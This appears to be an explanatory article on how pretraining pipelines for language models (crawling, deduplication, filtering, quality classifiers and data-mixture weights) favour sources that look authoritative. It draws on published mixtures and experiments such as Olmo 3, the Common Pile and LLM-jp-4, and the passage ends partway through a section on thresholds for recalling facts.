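# How language-model pretraining gives weight to sources that look authoritative

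## How web text becomes training data

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each token (a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word) that could come next. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Much of that text comes from the web, and most open projects get their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a nonprofit of the same name.

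Developers discard most of this archive before training and repeat parts of the rest, so a model may train on an encyclopedia article several times but never on a forum post about the same subject. These choices give some sources more influence than others over what a model learns. They often favor sources that look authoritative, though none of the standard steps checks whether a page's claims are true.

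Many developers who release their models keep the training data private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory.

### From crawl to clean text

A crawler is a program that fetches pages by following links. Common Crawl's crawler cannot fetch everything, so it samples, and it samples some sites more heavily than others. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained the rule on the project's mailing list, replying to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*: a domain's harmonic centrality rank sets how many of its addresses the crawler samples. Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain lies to all the others in the web's network of links:

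H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over every other domain u

Here d is the number of links between the two domains, so a domain one link away adds 1 to the total and a domain four links away adds a quarter. Links from other site owners therefore give a well-connected site an initial advantage. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to inflate with artificial links than PageRank.

Other rules have the opposite effect. A site can block crawlers with a robots.txt file, and the crawler limits how often it requests pages from any one server. Common Crawl warns that, as a result, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented among the captured pages. The crawler also cuts off large files, so very long pages lose their endings.

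In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, a Common Crawl blog post about search-engine optimisers, Burns (2026) reasons that frequent crawling puts a site into more monthly archives and so into more training data. Appearing in more archives only partly increases a site's share of training data, because developers later remove repeated captures of the same page. A central domain still has an advantage because more of its different pages enter the archive.

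Each capture arrives as HTML, the markup behind a web page, with menus and advertisements around the text. An extractor strips these away, and developers usually run the same extractor on every page. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) applied identical filters to the output of three popular extractors and found that most of the pages that passed did so with only one of the three. One extractor generally drops tables, while another keeps them but can lose the contents of the cells. Developers can therefore unintentionally discard the figures that a statistics office publishes in tables, while keeping nearly everything from a site that writes in full paragraphs.

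Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, comes next in some pipelines. The web is full of repetition, because crawlers return to the same pages and sites republish one another's articles. Ettinger and colleagues remove it at three scales:

- For exact copies they compute a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that identical texts share, and keep one document per fingerprint.
- For near-copies they use MinHash, which condenses the short runs of words in a document into a small signature. Documents with many runs in common tend to have matching signatures. From each cluster they keep the most recently crawled document.
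- They then delete long passages that recur across the collection, such as standard footers, leaving at least one occurrence.

Deduplication removes most of the influence a source could gain from being copied. A press release that three hundred sites carry word for word ends up with about the same weight as one carried by a single site. Three hundred rewordings would mostly survive, because MinHash detects shared wording rather than shared meaning. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a pass that compares numerical representations of meaning. This pass catches, for instance, huge sets of tax-calculator pages that differ only in the place and the rate.

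Keeping only the newest copy of a text can preserve it under the address of a site that copied it, while the original publisher's page disappears. This damages the text's provenance, which is the record of where it came from, who made it and how it was changed. Not all developers want to discard the evidence of popularity that duplicates provide. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a scheme that uses duplicate counts to decide which documents to repeat later, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) treats a page's presence in several separately filtered collections as votes for its quality.

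Rule-based filters check countable features of a page. Typical rules discard pages that are very short or have too many symbols, too few letters, or too much repeated text. Developers also remove unwanted languages and use lists of addresses to block spam and adult sites. In the Olmo pipeline, these rules cut about 253 billion documents to 39 billion, and deduplication then left just under 10 billion.

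Apart from blocking certain addresses, the rules don't depend on who published a page, but they remove some kinds of writing more than others. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a filter against lines of uniform length, which may be sensible for computer code but would delete a good deal of poetry. Pages full of formulas fail a common rule that requires at least 80% of characters to be letters. In building *CuraWeb*, Li and colleagues lowered that threshold to 26%, loosened or dropped several other rules, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules entirely. Their version kept 87% of documents where the conventional thresholds would have kept 33%, so the choice of a few thresholds can greatly change how much of the web is used in training.

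The order of filtering and deduplication varies. Ettinger and colleagues apply the filtering rules first, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports the same order for another developer's models. The *CuraWeb* pipeline removes exact copies first, then filters, then removes near-copies. The order can affect which texts remain. If deduplication runs first and keeps a copy that a later rule rejects, the text is lost even though another copy would have passed.

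### Scoring and mixing

Developers rank the remaining pages by training a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. They train it on a reference set of trusted examples and a sample of ordinary web pages, and it learns the features that separate the two. A page scores well if it resembles the reference set, so an unknown site can score much higher by writing in that style, and an expert who writes in fragments can score poorly. Ettinger and colleagues sort their web pages into 24 topics and divide each topic into 20 tiers by score, which lets them drop the low tiers and repeat the high ones.

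Developers then settle the data mixture: the shares of the training tokens that they draw from each source, such as filtered web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedias. If a training run uses T tokens in all, and a source of n tokens receives the share w, then the number of times training passes over that source is

e = wT / n

These passes are called epochs, and less than one epoch means that training uses only part of the source. In an invented example, an encyclopedia holds 5 billion tokens, the filtered web holds 980 billion, and the developer plans to train on 1 trillion. A 2% share gives the encyclopedia 20 billion tokens, or four epochs. The web gets the other 98%, or one epoch. The encyclopedia makes up about 0.5% of the available text but 2% of the training text. Its source weight, meaning how heavily developers sample it relative to its size, is about four times that of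 the web.

Some developers set each source's share of the training data by judgement, and others by search. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted formulas that predict test performance from the shares, and chose the mixture with the best prediction, subject to a cap on repetition. This kind of search gives a source more weight when models trained on more of it do better on the chosen tests, so the weights depend on which tests are used.

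Developers also repeat some pages within the web portion. Ettinger and colleagues include the highest-scoring pages up to seven times, and *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar policy of giving extra exposure to data its developers rate highly. The classifier's score then works much like a source weight, except that it applies to pages rather than publishers.

### Prediction without a test of truth

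Pretraining itself is simple to state. At each position in a document the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The quantity it drives down is the loss:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

Each x is a token, and each p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

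The training formula does not depend on whether a sentence is true, so predicting a false sentence in the data reduces the loss in the same way as predicting a true one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in pretraining data are not labeled true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language.

Correct statements may still have an indirect advantage, because mistakes tend to differ from one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small models and mathematics problems that each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In the main comparison, the largest model modestly favoured the right answers when the errors were random, but no model favoured them when the errors followed one consistent rule. The setting is artificial, but the result suggests that the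 training objective gives little protection against a falsehood that many pages state in the same way.

A language model would still make up some facts even if all its training text were accurate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They predict that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model will invent wrong answers for at least about a fifth of birthdays. How often a fact is repeated therefore affects whether a model gets it right, even when nobody disputes it.

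After pretraining, many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on a more selective mixture of data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it for a phase that mixes specialised data with general text. This phase comes before posttraining, which adapts the model to a narrower target, such as following instructions. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, list refining data quality as one of the purposes of midtraining.

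A small source can make up a much larger share of midtraining than of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues pretrain on almost 6 trillion tokens, then midtrain on 100 billion. One pass over a source of 5 billion tokens would make up less than a thousandth of the first stage but a twentieth of the second, so they save small, valuable sources for midtraining. Much of their midtraining text is machine-made, some of it through rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites existing text in another style.

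Continued pretraining, a related practice, trains a finished model further on next-token prediction using new documents. Liu and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of midtraining, in which the mixture contains no general text.

### Counting one claim

Suppose an encyclopedia gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and ten web pages give 1932. The filters discard five of the pages, and each source is trained on for the same number of epochs as in the invented mixture above.

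| | Encyclopedia (1931) | Web pages (1932) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 1 | 10 |
| Pages left after filtering | 1 | 5 |
| Epochs | 4 | 1 |
| Times the claim occurs in training | 4 | 5 |

The web pages outnumbered the encyclopedia ten to one in the crawl, and in training they lead by five to four. To see what this could do to a model, imagine that the same words precede the date every time. Let p be the probability that the model gives to 1931, and 1 − p the probability it gives to 1932. Training pushes p towards the value that minimises

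−4 log p − 5 log(1 − p)

which is p = 4/9, or 44%. The raw counts would have given 1/11, or 9%. Nothing in the calculation depends on when the bridge opened.

Small changes earlier in the process greatly affect the result. If the ten web pages were near-copies of one article, deduplication would leave one of them, and 1931 would rise to 80%. If all ten had distinct wording and a style that the classifier scored highly, 1931 would fall to 29%. These counts are only a baseline, because real documents do not share identical wording before the date, and a model can learn to continue encyclopedic prose with one year and a travel blog with the other.

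### Name, appearance and usefulness

Developers chose the encyclopedia by name and repeated it for four epochs, regardless of what any particular article looks like. They also use lists of blocked addresses to exclude particular sources.

The surviving web pages passed the filters largely because they looked authoritative. The filters were rules and a classifier applied to each page's text, so an anonymous page written in a suitable style could have done as well as a page from a learned society.

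A model may also learn which text is useful for predicting other text. This effect is harder to see because it does not change how often a claim appears in the training data. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) write that knowing what a Wikipedia article contains probably helps more in predicting other documents than knowing what a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board, contains. If a model learns such differences during training, one occurrence of a claim in a useful source might change its answers more than one occurrence elsewhere.

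Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a model internalises a statement when it treats the statement as true in answering related questions. A model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would send someone looking for the tower to Rome. A model can internalise some sources more than others only if something indicates where each text comes from. The text's style may be enough, or developers can put a source label, such as a web domain, before the document. A text that helps a model predict other documents is not necessarily accurate, since a falsehood that many documents repeat also helps predict them.

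## How much weight named sources get

Developers who publish a data mixture usually list its parts by name, such as Wikipedia, the research-paper archive arXiv, a collection of patents, and a filtered copy of the web. The number of times training goes through a source, called its epochs, is the source's share of the mixture times the total training tokens, divided by the source's size in tokens. Training can therefore repeat a small source many times even if it makes up a tiny share of the mixture.

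*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained for about 1 trillion tokens on a collection of openly licensed text. The smallest source was the Public Domain Review, an online journal about old art and books, with only seven megabytes of text. The developers trained on it six times, but it still made up just 0.001% of the mixture. Patents, the largest source after filtering, made up 4.1%, although the developers used only a quarter of them. An average sentence in the journal therefore appeared 24 times as often as an average sentence in a patent, even though patents took up about 4,000 times as much of the training run as the journal.

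A source's share of the mixture and its number of epochs can also move in opposite directions. Kandpal and colleagues ended training with a short stage of 37.5 billion tokens from selected sources. In that stage, the Wikimedia Foundation's wikis, which include Wikipedia, rose from 8.6% to 15.3% of the mixture, while their number of epochs fell from six to 0.4. The number of epochs probably matters more for whether a model learns a particular fact, while the share probably matters more for how much a source shapes the model's writing in general.

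### Wikipedia in the early mixtures

Three well-known models from 2020 to 2023 all repeated Wikipedia:

| Model | Wikipedia's share of the mixture | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3% | 3.4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 4.8% | 3.2 |
| First LLaMA (2023) | 4.5% | 2.45 |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, says the developers deliberately did not weight sources in proportion to their size, because lightly filtered web text tends to be of lower quality than curated datasets. Filtered Common Crawl held 410 billion tokens and supplied 60% of the 300 billion tokens used in training, or 0.44 epochs. Wikipedia got 3.4 epochs, almost eight times as many. (Xalculating from the paper's rounded figures for Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens and a 3% share, gives 3.0 epochs.)

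*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), on a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, repeats this reasoning. However, the model's most repeated source was OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It got 3.6 epochs, slightly more than Wikipedia.

Megatron-Turing NLG's developers took most of their datasets from the Pile, an influential collection of 22 sources. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the Pile's parts by effective size, which includes any repetition. Wikipedia accounts for 19 of about 1,254 gibibytes, or 1.5%.

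*LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta's first LLaMA models trained on most of their data only once, with Wikipedia and books as the exceptions. The models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens went through Wikipedia 2.45 times. Others in the family trained on 1 trillion tokens with the same shares, which works out to only about 1.75 passes over Wikipedia. How often a model trains on a source therefore depends on the total number of training tokens as well as the source's share.

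### Mathematics and code in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has a very different mixture. Ettinger and colleagues report the number of tokens available from each source and the number in the final pretraining mixture, and dividing the second by the first gives the epochs:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
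| Science PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| FineMath (mathematical web pages) | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |
| All sources | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% | 0.64 |

For arXiv, the formula gives 0.0086 × 5.93 trillion ÷ 21.4 billion, or about 2.4 epochs.

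This model's training no longer repeated encyclopedic text, and left out about a third of it. Instead, it repeated mathematics, code and arXiv papers, but not all academic writing. The science PDFs, a far larger collection than arXiv, got less than one epoch.

The reputation of the publisher explains little of this pattern. Ettinger and colleagues say they include arXiv mainly because its files preserve LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use for formulas, so that the model learns to format mathematics correctly. FineMath, the most repeated source, is a set of Common Crawl pages from many publishers that a classifier scored highly as mathematical teaching material. The mixture table lists FineMath by name, but the classifier judged each page by its content and appearance. The weight given to ordinary web pages also varies widely around the average, because training repeats the highest-scoring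 pages.

Ettinger and colleagues try not to repeat any source more than about four to seven times, but this limit does not explain Wikipedia's small share. Four epochs would have given Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.25% of the mixture, about six times what they received.

### Six passes for small sources

Kandpal and colleagues set the Common Pile's weights by hand, with some help from experiments. For each source that was large enough, they trained a model on that source alone for 28 billion tokens and tested its knowledge and common sense. A source's size was a poor guide to its quality. They raised the weights of sources whose models did well and lowered the others, capping each source at six epochs in a run of 1 trillion tokens.

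The smaller sources did not hold enough text for this test, so Kandpal and colleagues assumed they were of high quality and set them to six epochs as well. These sources include a community recipe site, the design documents of the Python programming language and the debates of the British Parliament. They have little in common except that someone had chosen each by name.

Project Gutenberg's public-domain books got one epoch, wikis outside the Wikimedia Foundation got four, and Wikimedia's own wikis got six. Filtering had already cut the outside wikis from 437 gigabytes to 14, so they made up 1.4% of the mixture, compared with 8.6% for Wikimedia's.

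Wikimedia's large share also reflects a shortage of other text. The Common Pile includes only openly licensed text, which leaves 58 gigabytes of general web pages after filtering, about the same as the 57 gigabytes from Wikimedia. An encyclopedia makes up a much larger share of a collection like this than of one built from the whole web.

The developers trained a second model for 2 trillion tokens, on two passes through the same mixture. Some sources reached 16 epochs, counting the final stage, and Kandpal and colleagues warn that so much repetition probably brings diminishing returns.

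### Weights from many small training runs

A developer can also search for good weights by training many small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict which mixture would work best.

In *RegMix*, Liu and colleagues used 512 very small models trained on parts of the Pile to choose how much weight to give each source. How well a model predicted ordinary web text was a better guide to its scores on standard tests than how well it predicted Wikipedia. They had expected models that predicted Wikipedia well to do well on the tests, partly because many of the tests draw on it. They therefore searched for the mixture that would produce the best models at predicting web text, and arrived at 87% web pages and 1.6% Wikipedia. A model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 47.3 on the tests after training on this mixture, compared with 45.1 for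 a mixture with weights chosen by people and 46.8 for the web pages alone.

This is weaker evidence against encyclopedias than it may seem, because a search for good predictions of web text is likely to choose web text. The web-only model's good score is stronger evidence, but most of the tests measured common sense and reading, and the models were too small to do much better than chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

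The comparison mixture is also odd because it gives Wikipedia 11.7%, far more than the 1.5% implied by the Pile's own sizes. Liu and colleagues took the weights from another paper and rescaled them to the 17 parts of the Pile that were still available. The rescaling cannot explain the gap, because Wikipedia would make up only about 4% even without the five largest parts. The search therefore left Wikipedia close to its original share of the Pile. Two other automatic methods in the same comparison gave it 5.0% and 8.6%, so a weight chosen by an algorithm is not necessarily more objective than one chosen by hand.

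Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version of this method that they developed for Olmo 3. They train models of 30 million parameters, and they find that about three runs per source are enough. For each test i, they fit the formula

predicted error = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁p₁ + aᵢ₂p₂ + … + aᵢₘpₘ)

where each p is the share of one source and the numbers c and a come from the small runs. A negative a means that more of that source reduces the error. They then look for the shares with the lowest average error, with a penalty for straying far from the sources' natural proportions, because predictions from small models are imperfect. Each share must also satisfy

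p ≤ kn / T

where n is the number of tokens in the source, T is the length of the training run and k is the largest number of epochs allowed. This is the epochs formula turned into a limit.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues planned for a run of 1 trillion tokens with a limit of four epochs. Wikipedia made up 0.16% of the available text, and two variants of their search raised its share to 1.8% and 1.2% of the run, or about 1.8 and 1.2 epochs. FineMath rose from 0.5% to 13.6% in both variants, which is exactly the four-epoch limit. Without that limit, the search would presumably have repeated FineMath more.

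The limit affects other sources too. When Chen and colleagues relaxed it in a test on web topics, the share of pages on software development grew and the share on literature shrank. Literature had apparently received some of its weight because text that improved the test scores more was in short supply.

The experiment gave Wikipedia a much larger share than the 0.04% it has in Olmo 3. The length of the run explains part of the difference. Olmo 3 trained on almost 6 trillion tokens, so a 1.8% share would have meant about 28 epochs over its 3.69 billion tokens of encyclopedic text. (The experiment's version had 10.1 billion tokens.) Length cannot explain all of the difference, because Olmo 3 used less of Wikipedia than even a four-epoch limit would allow.

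People still make many of the decisions in such a search. Ettinger and colleagues fixed the mixture at 75% web text and 25% code while choosing weights for programming languages. They found that switching to tests that emphasise question answering, mathematics or code produced mixtures suited to each. The tests in *Olmix* include SQuAD and Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia articles. A search could therefore raise Wikipedia's weight because test writers used it, even if its articles are no more accurate than other sources.

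### The crawler's earlier choice

Common Crawl favors some sites before any developer sets a weight, because it samples more addresses from domains with high harmonic centrality. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

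The domains with the most pages in December 2025 included wikipedia.org and europa.eu, the official site of the European Union. They also included ebay.com, the blog host blogspot.com and fandom.com, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias about games and television series. A site's central position in the link network can reflect its usefulness or popularity as easily as its reliability, and a host such as Blogspot carries work by many unrelated authors.

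A mixture table does not show how many pages the crawler captured from each site. If the crawler captures twice as many different pages from a site, and the filters keep the same proportion, a model will train on about twice as much text from that site. The table will still have a single line for Common Crawl, with the same share and the same number of epochs.

### Does every mixture favor Wikipedia?

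The common claim that every known mixture upweights Wikipedia is true of GPT-3, LLaMA and the Common Pile, but for Olmo 3 it depends on what "upweight" means. Olmo 3 did not repeat the encyclopedic text, since pretraining used only about two-thirds of it. Wikipedia and Wikibooks did have a very slightly larger share of the mixture (0.042%) than of the available text (0.040%). They got 0.68 epochs, compared with 0.55 for ordinary web pages, but the mathematical pages in FineMath got more than six times as many epochs as Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

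Olmo 3 does not establish a general trend either. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model family, give curated sources a weight of 8.

Several leading developers do not publish their data mixtures. OpenAI published GPT-3's in 2020, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose how it had built the training data. Ettinger and colleagues criticise developers who release their models without disclosing this information, and cite Alibaba's Qwen 3 as an example. The detailed tables come from older models and from projects committed to openness, and current commercial models may use quite different weights.

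Even a complete table would understate how much Wikipedia text a model is trained on, because some of it comes from the web portion. When Liu and colleagues selected 100 web domains with plenty of text in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the English Wikipedia was one of them. Other sites also republish its articles. Kandpal and colleagues remove near-copies across all their sources, which should eliminate most of this overlap. Ettinger and colleagues describe deduplication within their web text and take Wikipedia from a separate download, so an article could appear in both.

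Olmo 3's mixture contains 2.51 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks and 4.51 trillion from the web. If Wikipedia articles and their copies made up more than about 0.06% of the web tokens, the model would train on more Wikipedia text from the web than from the dedicated Wikipedia and Wikibooks source. The mixture table does not list Wikipedia's share of the web tokens.

During Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues used 3 billion tokens of machine-written questions and answers based on Wikipedia. That was 3% of the midtraining mixture, and more text than they took directly from Wikipedia for pretraining. They used even more similar material based on Reddit posts, 5.9 billion tokens.

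The Common Pile also contains question sets, in a group of datasets originally made for training models on specific tasks. The group includes the question set SQuAD and Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia articles. Much of the group has nothing to do with Wikipedia, and the whole group makes up 0.5% of the main mixture and 4.6% of the final stage.

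## What changing a source's weight does to a model

A published mixture gives a source's weight but not the effect of that weight on the model. To measure the effect, researchers train models that differ only in their mixtures and then compare them. They can compare at least three outcomes:

- benchmark scores, or how many questions a model answers correctly on standard tests
- recalled facts, or whether a model can complete particular statements from a source, such as a person's birthplace
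- disputed claims, or which answer a model gives when its sources contradict one another

Changing a source's weight may affect a model's skill in a subject, its recall of facts, or its answers on disputed claims without affecting the other two. Training on more textbooks could help a model with science questions without helping it recall people's birthplaces. A model could also remember what an encyclopedia says about a border dispute and still give the answer that appears on more web pages. The experiments below measured benchmark scores, recalled facts, or how well a model predicts unseen text, but none measured answers on disputed claims.

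### Weights and benchmark scores

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) tested 13 mixtures of sources before training a family of Japanese models. Each source could have a weight of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. For each mixture, they trained a 7.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and averaged its scores on a collection of Japanese tests. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so they used the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next.

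Their baseline gave every source the same weight. The resulting mixture was 91.1% English and only 3.5% Japanese, and 97.3% of it was unfiltered web text. 河原 (2025), in *日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの開発のためのコーパス構築*, a set of slides by team member Daisuke Kawahara, lists further runs that used the high-quality sources two, four and eight times. The team adopted a mixture with eight:

| Text | Weight |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books, papers, mathematics, code and other curated sources | 8 |
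| Large Japanese web collections | 4 |
| English web pages with a high educational score | 4 |
| English web pages with a medium score | 1 |
| English web pages with a low score | 0 |
| Chinese and Korean web pages | 1 |

The top group is described as "curated", but it includes 82 billion tokens of Reddit posts, a large set of patents and several smaller Japanese web collections.

Training went through a source with a weight of 8 about 2.3 times in the first phase of pretraining, not eight times. Multiplying every source's size by its weight gives about 21.9 trillion tokens, but that phase used 6.3 trillion, so the number of passes was 8 × 6.3 / 21.9. By the end of pretraining, the source had been used about 3.7 times. Wikipedia, in all four languages together, made up about 0.4% of the weighted mixture, compared with 0.06% of the available text.

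For these runs, Liu and colleagues give the winning weights but no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The winning mixture also raised the Japanese share to about 16%. That would probably have helped on Japanese tests even if the weights of Wikipedia, books and papers had stayed the same.

Effect sizes are reported for a later set of eight runs, which tested five changes to the mixture. Each run continued training an 8-billion-parameter model for about 210 billion tokens. One change cut English web text by halving the weight of high-scoring pages and dropping medium-scoring ones. It made no clear difference on either of two test collections. Only adding machine-rewritten mathematical web pages met the study's standard for a meaningful improvement, and only on one of the collections. Eight runs are too few to fully separate the effects of five changes from the effects of combining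 them, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm from cutting the web text.

An average score can also hide opposite effects. 高橋, 蔵内 and colleagues (2026), in *日本語 LLMの事前学習データの品質・構成が性能に与える影響*, trained models of 1.46 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each, using different samples of Japanese web pages. After they removed the worst pages, a random sample of the rest gave the best overall score. The pages that a classifier rated most educational gave the best score on general knowledge but a lower overall score.

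高橋 and colleagues also compared two mixtures in which highly rated pages supplied about 24% of the tokens. The mixture that repeated some of those pages word for word did worse overall than the one without repeats, but better on general knowledge. A developer who cares mainly about general knowledge might therefore choose different weights from one who cares about the average.

### Word overlap with the tests

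Part of a gain in benchmark scores may come from vocabulary. Many multiple-choice tests attach each candidate answer to the question and select the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than having the model write an answer. Training on text with vocabulary similar to the test's can improve these selections without making the model better at other tasks.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured the match between a test and a body of training text with the formula

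mismatch = −sum of Q(w) log₂ P(w) over every word w in the test

Here Q(w) is the word's share of the test and P(w) is its share of the training text. Suppose "orbit" makes up 1% of a test. If it occurs once in every 40,000 words of the training text, it adds 0.01 × log₂ 40,000, or 0.153 bits, to the mismatch. If it occurs once in every 10,000 words, it adds 0.133 bits.

Kim and colleagues trained models of 3.36 billion parameters on three web collections. On each of eight tests, models trained on collections with lower vocabulary mismatch scored higher. The collections also differ in other ways, so the researchers then varied the vocabulary within a single collection. They kept the 20% of pages whose words best matched seven tests, trained new models on 70 billion tokens from those pages, and compared them with models trained on random pages.

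For 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier rated educational, the selection raised the average score on the seven tests from 59.1% to 61.9%. The average on four other tests rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

Test questions copied into the training data explain little of the gain. In another web collection, Kim and colleagues removed documents that shared runs of 13 words with the tests, selected pages again and retrained the models. The gain fell from 4.1 points to 3.4.

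When a developer raises a source's weight because test scores improve, that source may be the one whose vocabulary is closest to the tests. Wikipedia is an obvious candidate, since several common tests draw on it. The model does get better at those tests, but the higher scores can overstate how much it has improved in general.

This word measure did not predict scores on tests of grammar or arithmetic, or on a test in other languages. It also relies on spaces to separate words, so it is hard to use it to check whether overlap helped LLM-jp-4's chosen mixture on Japanese tests.

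### Why short test runs can mislead

Developers often choose source weights in short training runs and then use them in a much longer one. This can fail when a source is small, because the long run has to repeat it many more times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters.

They mixed ordinary web pages with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's highest-rated articles, or with about as much text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They trained models of five sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted unseen text from the curated source. For their largest model, the best share of WikiText was very different in the short and full runs:

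| | Short run | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 232 million | 3.74 billion |
| Best share of WikiText | 100% | 15% |
| Epochs over WikiText at that share | 2 | 4.8 |
| Epochs if WikiText were the whole mixture | 2 | 32 |

In the short training run, using only WikiText required just two passes through the dataset, and this was the best mixture for predicting similar articles. In the full run, the same mixture would have required 32 passes, well past the point where more repetition helped much. The best mixture for the full run was 85% ordinary web text, even for predicting unseen Wikipedia articles.

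The correction that Zhou and colleagues tested is to shrink the sources along with the training run. The number of epochs is wT / n, where w is the source's share, so dividing both the run and the source by S leaves it unchanged:

w(T/S) / (n/S) = wT / n

With S = 16, the short run would use only about 7.3 million tokens of WikiText, so a 15% share would give the same 4.8 epochs as in the full run. For the largest model, one shrunken run predicted the best share to within 10 percentage points, while the ordinary short run was off by 85. For a model of 757 million parameters, the shrunken run was off by 5 points and the ordinary short run by 75.

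The correction failed for the smallest model, which did best with about 24 epochs of WikiText in the full run. The shrunken source did not contain enough different text for it to learn from. The correction is most useful when a developer can do only one short run. Extending the trend from ordinary runs of two different lengths to the full length usually worked about as well.

Zhou and colleagues then combined WikiText, PubMed and web text. Three sources allowed more possible mixtures, so a single shrunken run was no longer enough. For the 757-million-parameter model, two shrunken runs of different lengths led to the best mixture they found, with 65% web text and 17.5% from each curated source. For a 124-million-parameter model, the best mixture was 45% web text, 25% WikiText and 30% PubMed, and four shrunken runs led to a mixture that performed almost as well. The best weight therefore depends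 on model size as well as the length of training.

The test runs for LLM-jp-4 also repeated data less than the full pretraining did. With the final weights, a run of 400 billion tokens covers only about 15% of a source with a weight of 8, so it cannot reveal any harm from repetition. The full pretraining went over those sources about 3.7 times. The harm was probably small in this case, because earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite found that training on the same text for up to about four epochs works roughly as well as training on new text.

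### Thresholds for recalling facts

A model can predict Wikipedia's prose well without remembering the facts in it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured recall directly by inventing people and giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these facts into short biographies with varied wording, mixed the biographies into web text, and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned only if the model completed a sentence about it exactly.

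Models recalled almost nothing from the biographies until the biographies' share of the mixture passed a threshold. Models of 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies at shares of up to 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, models of 410 million parameters stayed near zero at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Similarly, at a fixed share, small models recalled almost nothing, while models above a certain size recalled most of the facts.

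Longer training helped little below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 16 times as many tokens and the 410-million-parameter model on 4 times as many. Each biography then appeared at least a couple of hundred times, yet accuracy remained near zero.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room for information, and training fills that room with whatever reduces the loss most. Let r be the share of fact-rich text in the mixture and p the probability that a given fact comes up at any position in that text. Let v be the reduction in loss on web text from one more bit of storage. Storing facts is worthwhile when

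r × p > (1 − r) × v

The value of v falls as models get larger, because a larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text.

In an invented example, the fact-rich text covers a million equally common facts, so p is one in a million, and v is 0.2 millionths of a bit. The table gives the benefit of one more bit of storage, in ten-millionths of a bit of loss:

| Situation | Benefit if used for facts | Benefit if used for web text | Does the model store facts? |
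|---|---|---|---|
| Facts get a 10% share | 1.0 | 1.8 | No |
| Facts get a 20% share | 2.0 | 1.6 | Yes |
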